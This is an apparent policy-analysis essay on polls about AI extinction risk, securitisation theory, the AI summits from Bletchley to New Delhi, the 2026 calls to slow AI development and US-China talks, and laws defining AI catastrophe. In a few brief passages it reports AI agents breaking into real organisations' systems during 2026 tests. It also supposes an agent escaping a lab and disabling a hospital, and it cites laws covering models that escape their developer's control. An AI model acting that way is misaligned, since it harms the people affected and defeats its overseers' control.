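Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a much longer message than a sentence in an online survey, which gives people little reason to change their minds. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Trippenbach and colleagues had expected people to dismiss the sentence used as its title. After the talk, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to Soares for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

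About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

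The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

The survey also quoted the 2023 extinction statement and asked whether people agreed with it. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, which is only two more people, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, so agreement depends heavily on who is asked.

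The audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction. Forty people who took the first survey did not take the second, and some may have left because the talk didn't convince them. Nobody surveyed a comparable group who missed the event. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the paper's two authors. The results show that people already interested in the subject can become more worried after an hour of discussion, but not how long the worry lasts or whether anyone acted on it.

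### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Campaigners may not need to mention extinction to win support for strict rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

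The proposal's purpose mattered most. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. Both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, which makes the overall gap smaller, so people choosing between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal must have chosen safety roughly 61% of the time. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China, where chance could explain it.

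In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. The researchers did not try to change these perceptions, so the result does not show that raising perceived risk would strengthen the preference. Cautious people may both see more risk in AI and prefer stricter rules. The experiment also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and its safety option covered harm of any kind, so it shows broad support for regulation but not which danger would increase that support.

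### The polls of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues did their fieldwork before the AI incidents and insiders' warnings of summer 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

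A *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September asked how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* uses the total of all three groups in its headline, but the figure is 37% if seeing a moderate risk doesn't count as fear.

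These polls are consistent with the message test. An October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) asked about several goals separately. About eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Someone can hold both views and still pick the jobs message when forced to choose. People can also worry about AI but rank other problems higher. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

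Answers to questions about slowing AI down depend heavily on the choices a pollster offers. The *Politico* poll offered a pause or continued development, while Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down.

| Choice | *Politico* | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 48% | 30% |
| Slow down | Not offered | 47% |

In the *Politico* poll, 48% of respondents chose a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, where people could choose to slow down instead, 30% chose to stop and 77% chose one or the other, so both opponents of a pause and supporters of any restraint could cite it. The polls used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found a similar effect within one study. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose standards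 instead.

Answers about competition with China depend just as much on wording. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also wanted the US to develop it faster than China. Many people apparently want both safety and a lead, and choose safety only when they can't have both.

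Wording also makes it hard to tell whether the events of 2026 changed opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% gave that answer in February, and in the October poll 64% thought development was too fast. However, 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while the October answers left almost no room for undecided people. Without the undecided, the share worried about speed would have fallen from 75% to 65%, which is hard to believe after that summer's events. Neither comparison reliably measures change.

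Even the effect of age is unclear. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. But in the October poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow age. Campaigners should therefore be careful about designing an extinction campaign for young adults just because the theme ranked fourth instead of last in one test.

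### What worries AI researchers

Critics of the extinction framing often cite a University College London survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) first reported on the survey, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the 3% figure. The survey team invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

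The researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk received 3.4%, but they counted several related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The five total 12%, slightly more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. The true share worried about losing control of AI is probably between 3.4% and 12%, because some answers fell into more than one category and not all concerned catastrophe. Present harms also received small shares when counted this way, with 4.5% for bias and 0.9% for fraud.

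The open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it measures what comes to mind first, not how likely people think a disaster is. A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions.

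The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so sceptics who quit partway could hardly have changed the median. This is convincing about people who started the survey, but Dietterich never started it. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has a similar problem, because fewer than one in ten of the people they invited responded.

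*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts, produced evidence that either side could cite. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since an engineer may think the warnings are exaggerated and still want colleagues to look into the risks. She might well name misinformation as her greatest worry.

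## Humanity or the nation as the party at risk: the summits and the 2026 calls to slow down

Warnings about extinction concern a risk to all of humanity, which has no common government. The officials who could act on them are responsible for protecting their own countries, often from one another. Since 2023 these officials have described advanced AI both as a danger to everyone and as a contest their own side must win. The two descriptions lead to different policies, and political scientists have a theory about why the second usually prevails.

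### Presenting an issue as a threat to survival

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people will accept exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists its parts: an influential speaker, something to protect, a threat to its existence, measures that go beyond ordinary politics, and an audience that accepts or rejects them. In 2020, for example, ministers warned that Covid-19 would overwhelm hospitals, and most people accepted stay-at-home orders that they would not have accepted for seasonal flu. Success depends on persuading the audience, so a government can securitise an unreal danger or fail to securitise a real one.

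Security policy usually aims to protect a state. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver used the word "macrosecuritisation" for cases where the thing to be protected is larger than a state, and the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears applied the idea to humanity as a whole. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that security policy should put humanity's survival at its centre, and that treating a threat to everyone as a matter of national security could make the threat worse. He finished a doctoral dissertation on the subject shortly before his death in March 2023.

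The dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, asks why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. Sears's answer is that the outcome depends on the great powers, because no world authority can act on everyone's behalf. If their leaders mainly see a threat to humanity, they may agree on joint action. If they mainly see a threat to the nation, their fear of one another outweighs their fear of the common danger. Three conditions affect which view wins:

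1. how stable the balance of power is
2. how much influence the people making each case have at home, and what they stand to gain
3. what political leaders themselves believe about the threat

Sears studied the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Failure is common but not inevitable, since governments agreed to ban biological weapons and protected the ozone layer.

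A few historical cases can't establish the direction of causation. Rivalry may lead governments to talk about national security, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Sears's first condition allows for this. He also sets a demanding test, counting an attempt as a failure unless states do enough to reduce or remove the danger. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for a different explanation of the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change. They focus on how people think about time, since accepting a warning of this kind means accepting that humanity's time might run out.

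### The bomb

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones (2025) recalls in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activity everywhere, starting with uranium mining. It would have the right to inspect any country, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

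The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to explain why the world still has nuclear weapons. The accompanying summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. First, when scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered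 the idea. Second, by the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to rely on the weapons.

The other reason is that nuclear weapons may make major wars rarer but the eventual war far worse. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A leader with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem acceptable in exchange for peace, but over a century the risk is 63%. Each generation can accept the risk for the same reason and leave most of the danger to later generations.

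AI may not follow this pattern. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect one dangerous transition, after which the risk would fall if the first systems were safe. The author doubts that making the first systems safe would be enough, because engineers might have to keep solving the problem as systems change. In that case, each new model could look like an acceptable gamble, just as each year of deterrence does.

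### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments came closest to treating AI as a danger to humanity at the Bletchley summit of November 2023. China and the United States joined the summit's declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. It also calls it urgent to address bias, privacy and fairness.

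Even so, the declaration is more cautious than the extinction statement of that May. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "humanity". The signatories described a common danger and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but they created no common authority. Each country would write its own policies, and the signatories accepted that these might differ with "national circumstances".

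At the Seoul summit in May 2024, safety became one of three aims when leaders called for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) adds that 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement the next day. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports an agreement to launch an international network of safety institutes, and 16 companies promised to set out which risks from their models they would consider intolerable.

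France changed both the name and the focus of the summit when it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with access, openness, jobs and energy. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

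Britain and the United States, which had led the work on catastrophic risk, both rejected the Paris text, which contained little about it. Britain wanted more about security, while Vance objected to heavy regulation and warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes. China, which had not joined the leaders' declaration on safety in Seoul, signed the Paris text.

The United States rejoined the endorsing countries at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that both the United States and China endorsed the final text, which is not binding. Of the four summit texts, its language is the closest to the long-run framing. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), calls for benefits "shared by humanity" and for attention to the world that "future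 generations will inherit".

Yet the New Delhi summit was the least concerned with catastrophe. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research. At the summit, talk of humanity and future generations referred mainly to who would share in the gains, so such language is a poor guide to whether a government is worried about extinction.

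| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it emphasised | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Catastrophic harm from frontier models, alongside present harms | Plans for shared research on risks |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusion | A network of safety institutes |
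| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | Access, openness and sustainability | Mostly projects on access and energy |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 | Wider access to AI's benefits | Voluntary initiatives |

The later New Delhi figure comes from Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, which also notes the declaration's respect for national sovereignty. That respect and the lack of obligations probably made the declaration easier to sign. Far more governments endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts than the main texts from Bletchley and Seoul, which had more to do with controlling dangerous models. This fits Sears's argument that broad agreement on a common threat is hard to keep, but it doesn't prove that a stricter text would have failed, because the summits had different hosts and purposes.

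### What changed at the institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The British institute continued much of its earlier work under its new name, including testing whether models could escape human control or help people make biological weapons. Ministers said that it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team with the Home office, the interior ministry, to study crimes such as fraud and the creation of child abuse images. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

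The institute dropped discrimination from its agenda and added fraud, while continuing its work on extreme risks. People who had feared that discrimination would lose its place were right about this institute. But ministers said the institute needed to concentrate on security and crime, and fraud is as much a present harm as an unfair loan decision.

The American change went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a move away from regulation. The center would still test models for dangers to national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also examine systems made by foreign rivals. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Testing a model for loss of control and comparing it with a rival's could use much of the same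 equipment, but they serve different purposes.

Britain promised £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, whereas Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Both decisions came before the institutes were renamed, so the change of framing does not explain the gap. When ministers announced the British money, they spoke of building the country's own "sovereign" capabilities as well as making AI safe, so a national argument helped secure funding for tests that could protect people everywhere.

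Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a similar mixture in official American language. They analysed 25 documents and public statements from government, technical organisations and the press, and labelled passages by theme. Military use accounted for 10.7% of the labels in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and 1.6% in Biden's 2023 executive order. Regulation accounted for 3.3% in the report and 20.3% in the order. The commission referred to China 696 times.

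They call the commission's approach threat-based because it names an enemy and calls for urgent action, and the order's approach risk-based because it treats harm as something to manage with rules and monitoring. Most of the scientific and technical statements they studied referred to humanity instead. A sample of 25 texts can show that these ways of talking exist, but not how common they are. A body set up to study national security also naturally discusses rivals more than an order covering the whole of government does.

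### The calls to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces. The statement warned of lost jobs and freedoms, and of "national security risks and even potential human extinction". The organisers gave people who disagreed on much else a reason to sign by naming several parties at risk.

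In 2026 AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests, which made the warnings about losing control much more concrete. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists his three steps: independent evaluators working inside companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

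The "we" in the title could mean the companies, the United States or everyone. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, but it gains little safety from slowing down if its competitors carry on, and American companies as a group face the same problem with China. Amodei uses both the global and the national framing, since he has also argued for years that the United States should keep China from getting advanced chips.

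Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (September 2026). The council seemed poorly suited to act for humanity, because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision and two of them are the leading rivals in AI. A year earlier, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

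Trump did not change course. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). He saw the danger as losing to China, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he does not want to share America's technological lead with it.

On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, though it may make dangerous practices easier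 to discover.

### A telephone line between rivals

In the same month, Trump reached an agreement with Xi Jinping, China's president, that tests Sears's theory. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that officials would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese governments' accounts of their dialogue on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both described its purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither named humanity as the party at risk in the passages quoted.

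Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was more specific in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the talks aim to protect both states and prevent misunderstandings between them. Bessent also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The quoted phrase could come from someone worried about human extinction, but protecting both states and preventing misunderstandings are ordinary diplomatic aims.

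Such a channel is useful even to governments that care only about themselves. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. A prompt call to explain the accident and share the technical details needed to stop the agent would help both countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave VOA a similar example, an accidental cyberattack on a hospital.

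But much of the channel was still undefined when the leaders announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a call, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

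Secrecy is a further obstacle, because a useful warning might reveal what a country's best system can do or how its engineers lost control of it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the present relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. The agreement supports Sears only in part, because rivalry limited what the two governments could do together but fear of an accident still gave them a subject to discuss.

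### Meta's AI chief and the response in Congress

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, published a warning that "how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence" (quoted in News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026). He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI systems that improved themselves without limits.

Wang based his argument on an announcement two days earlier by the mathematician Levent Alpöge that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cites a report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis, so AI would soon be able to automate that research. He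 saw the remaining requirements as specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experiments.

Those remaining problems could be larger than he suggests. A computer can check a formal proof without building anything, while testing an idea for a better AI model may take weeks on thousands of chips. The proof is strong evidence that AI can reason at the highest level in one field, but weaker evidence of how quickly AI could improve itself.

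Wang also criticised colleagues who assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only question left. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a second post in which he insisted "this path is not inevitable". He defended Meta by citing the White House accord and the company's decision to delay its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, wanted every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself.

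He did not propose a rule that would hold Meta or anyone else to this. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that his original post named no specific changes. A few hours earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been more specific, suggesting that laboratories agree on common limits based on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models. In a speech on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei had defended his company's promise to adjust its pace according to safety.

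Members of Congress went further than Wang. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", Common Dreams reported. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill for such a ban in September, suggested that people should do everything in their power to prevent AI from becoming independent of human control. He combined the warning about humanity with an attack on "Big Tech oligarchs".

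| Speaker | Party at risk, or goal to protect | Response proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September | America's lead over China | No brakes on development |
| Bessent, November | Both states, and "human judgment" | Shared warnings and testing methods |
| Wang, November | "Humanity" | A different path for the industry, without details |
| Sanders, November | People, from uncontrolled AI and from powerful companies | A pause and a ban on superintelligence |

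Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of Wang's post but objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated an international deal with China. The difference matters because an executive can speak for humanity without giving it any say in what his company does.

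### What each framing can achieve

A hypothetical example shows what a humanity-wide framing has to change. Two rival governments each decide whether to race. Racing is worth 10 units to each, because it either wins a lead or avoids falling behind. Each believes its own racing adds four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would hit both.

If a government counts that catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, racing brings an expected loss of 4 and a gain of 10, so it races whatever its rival does. If it counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 40 and it slows down. It doesn't need to care about foreigners or future generations in either case, since its own citizens would die too. But if it thinks racing adds only half a percentage point to the risk, rather than four, the expected loss falls to 5 and it races again, even though it still counts the catastrophe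 as a loss of 1,000.

Whether AI is framed as a risk to humanity or to the nation can affect how large a loss a government sees, but the framing isn't evidence of how likely that loss is. Truman and Stalin disagreed about how dangerous the bomb was, and Trump and the executives who briefed the Security Council seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some governments would probably slow down only if they were sure that their rivals had too. For those governments, inspectors and reliable evidence of compliance matter more than another declaration.

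A national framing has advantages. A country already has ministries, taxes and police, so it can act without waiting for a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears terrorists will use AI to design biological weapons. That government could require companies to build safeguards into their models and screen orders for dangerous DNA, which would protect people abroad too. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to reduce the risk that its adversaries would get them, and an international ban followed.

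The same framing can also lead to disaster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AGI development. If China responded in kind, each side would have less time for safety work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that, in an extreme case, a state that feared permanent defeat might bomb its rival's data centres before the rival could develop AGI.

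They conclude that the policies matter more than whether a government talks about the nation or humanity. This seems right, and it suggests that we can check any policy a government defends on national grounds by asking whether that government would be pleased if its rival copied it. Washington would be pleased if China screened DNA orders, but alarmed if China started a Manhattan Project for AGI. Protecting models from theft is a less clear case, because it annoys the rival but also keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists who threaten both countries.

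### Critics who fear the protectors

Some critics reject both descriptions because they think the people offering protection are the main danger. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of seeking rules that would favour their own companies. He argued that if their warnings succeeded, the result would be a real catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". He wanted companies to publish their models openly so that a few firms or governments could not decide what everybody's AI would do.

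LeCun's concern about concentrated power resembles longtermists' concern about lock-in, but his remedy, open publication, is very different. Publishing models openly makes it harder for one company to dominate, but a published model cannot be recalled if it turns out to help people build weapons. The weight each danger deserves depends partly on how capable the models are, and LeCun still doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence.

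Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who once led Twitter's work on ethical machine learning, puts the responsibility on companies. She uses the phrase "moral outsourcing" for talk that treats AI as if it made its own choices, which lets the people who built it escape blame. A warning that superintelligence threatens humanity can have this effect if it blames the machine without mentioning the company that built it. In a 2023 article for *Wired*, she also called for a global oversight body independent of companies and governments. Someone can therefore want institutions that act for everyone without making extinction the top priority.

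The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to Wang more bluntly in a post that Common Dreams quoted: "The risk isn’t the software. It’s the technofascists". She denies that superintelligence is coming, but her point about power does not depend on that prediction. Governments and employers can already use AI to watch people, and a more capable system would make them better at it.

A body strong enough to protect humanity would raise the same problem. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether Sears's proposal would safeguard humanity or globalise power. To enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, inspectors would need access to data centres in every major country, and somebody would have to control the inspectors. Wæver, who helped develop the theory of securitisation, has warned that states may use a threat as an excuse to expand their power.

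Governments can avoid some of this danger by using ordinary regulation where it is enough. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that no emergency is needed to justify making companies report how they train and test powerful models, since makers of medicines and aircraft already work under similar rules. Registering and controlling every system above a certain level of capability would be harder to justify without an emergency. The same is true of the ban that Ansari and Sanders want, whereas the White House accord's use of outside auditors needs no such justification.

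## Laws that define an AI catastrophe

The ban on superintelligence that Ansari and Sanders want is still a proposal, but three American states and the European Union have already passed laws on the gravest risks from AI. None of these laws uses extinction or the loss of humanity's future as its legal test. The American laws set thresholds for deaths, injuries and the dollar value of damage, while the European law gives no figure. The table compares them with SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed. In the table, "operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model.

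| Law | Harm | Developers covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" or, for some routes, $500 million in damage | Those whose models take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Be able to shut models down, release none that pose an unreasonable risk, hire yearly auditors | Never (vetoed September 2024) |
| California SB 53 | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Those using over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
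| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but report within 72 hours and register with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, plus yearly independent audits | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no figure | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

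### What counts as a catastrophe

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the harm in the table through a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
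2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. escape the control of its developer or user.

California's statute requires both the harm threshold and one of these three routes, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if any one were enough. New York and Illinois adopted almost the same wording as California's statute.

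The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk much more loosely. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and be able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because so many people use the models or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks.

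### Three test cases

| Case | SB 1047 | The three state laws in the table | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve gas attack kills 60 people | Probably covered | Covered if the model gave expert help | Covered |
| Biased hiring software affects a million applicants | Not covered | Not covered | Possible in principle, unlikely in practice |
| People slowly lose control, with no single event | Probably not covered | Not covered | Doubtful |

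Suppose that a terrorist makes nerve gas with expert help from a frontier model and kills 60 people. The attack passes the threshold of 50 in all three states, which count deaths and serious injuries together. But it would not qualify if the model's help consisted of information that the attacker could have found in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A truck bomb that killed 60 people would not qualify either, even if the model had planned every detail, because ordinary explosives are not on the list and a human was in charge. SB 1047 did not specify how many casualties were "mass", so a court would have had to decide whether 60 was enough.

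Even when a state law covers an attack, it might not punish the developer for the deaths. The developer must report the attack, and California can fine it up to $1 million for failing to do so or for breaking its own safety framework. The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to it. New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. A company that followed its framework, told the truth about it and reported on time would owe nothing under these laws, although victims' families could still sue it under ordinary law.

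The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have allowed much larger penalties. A developer whose violation caused a death could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, as well as damages. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

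The hiring case does not count as a catastrophe under the American state laws, even though it affects far more people. Nobody dies, and lost wages are not obviously lost property. If a court did count them, a million applicants who each lost a little over $1,000 would pass the $1 billion threshold. The case would still not qualify, because unfairly rejecting an applicant is not one of the three acts by a model that the laws cover.

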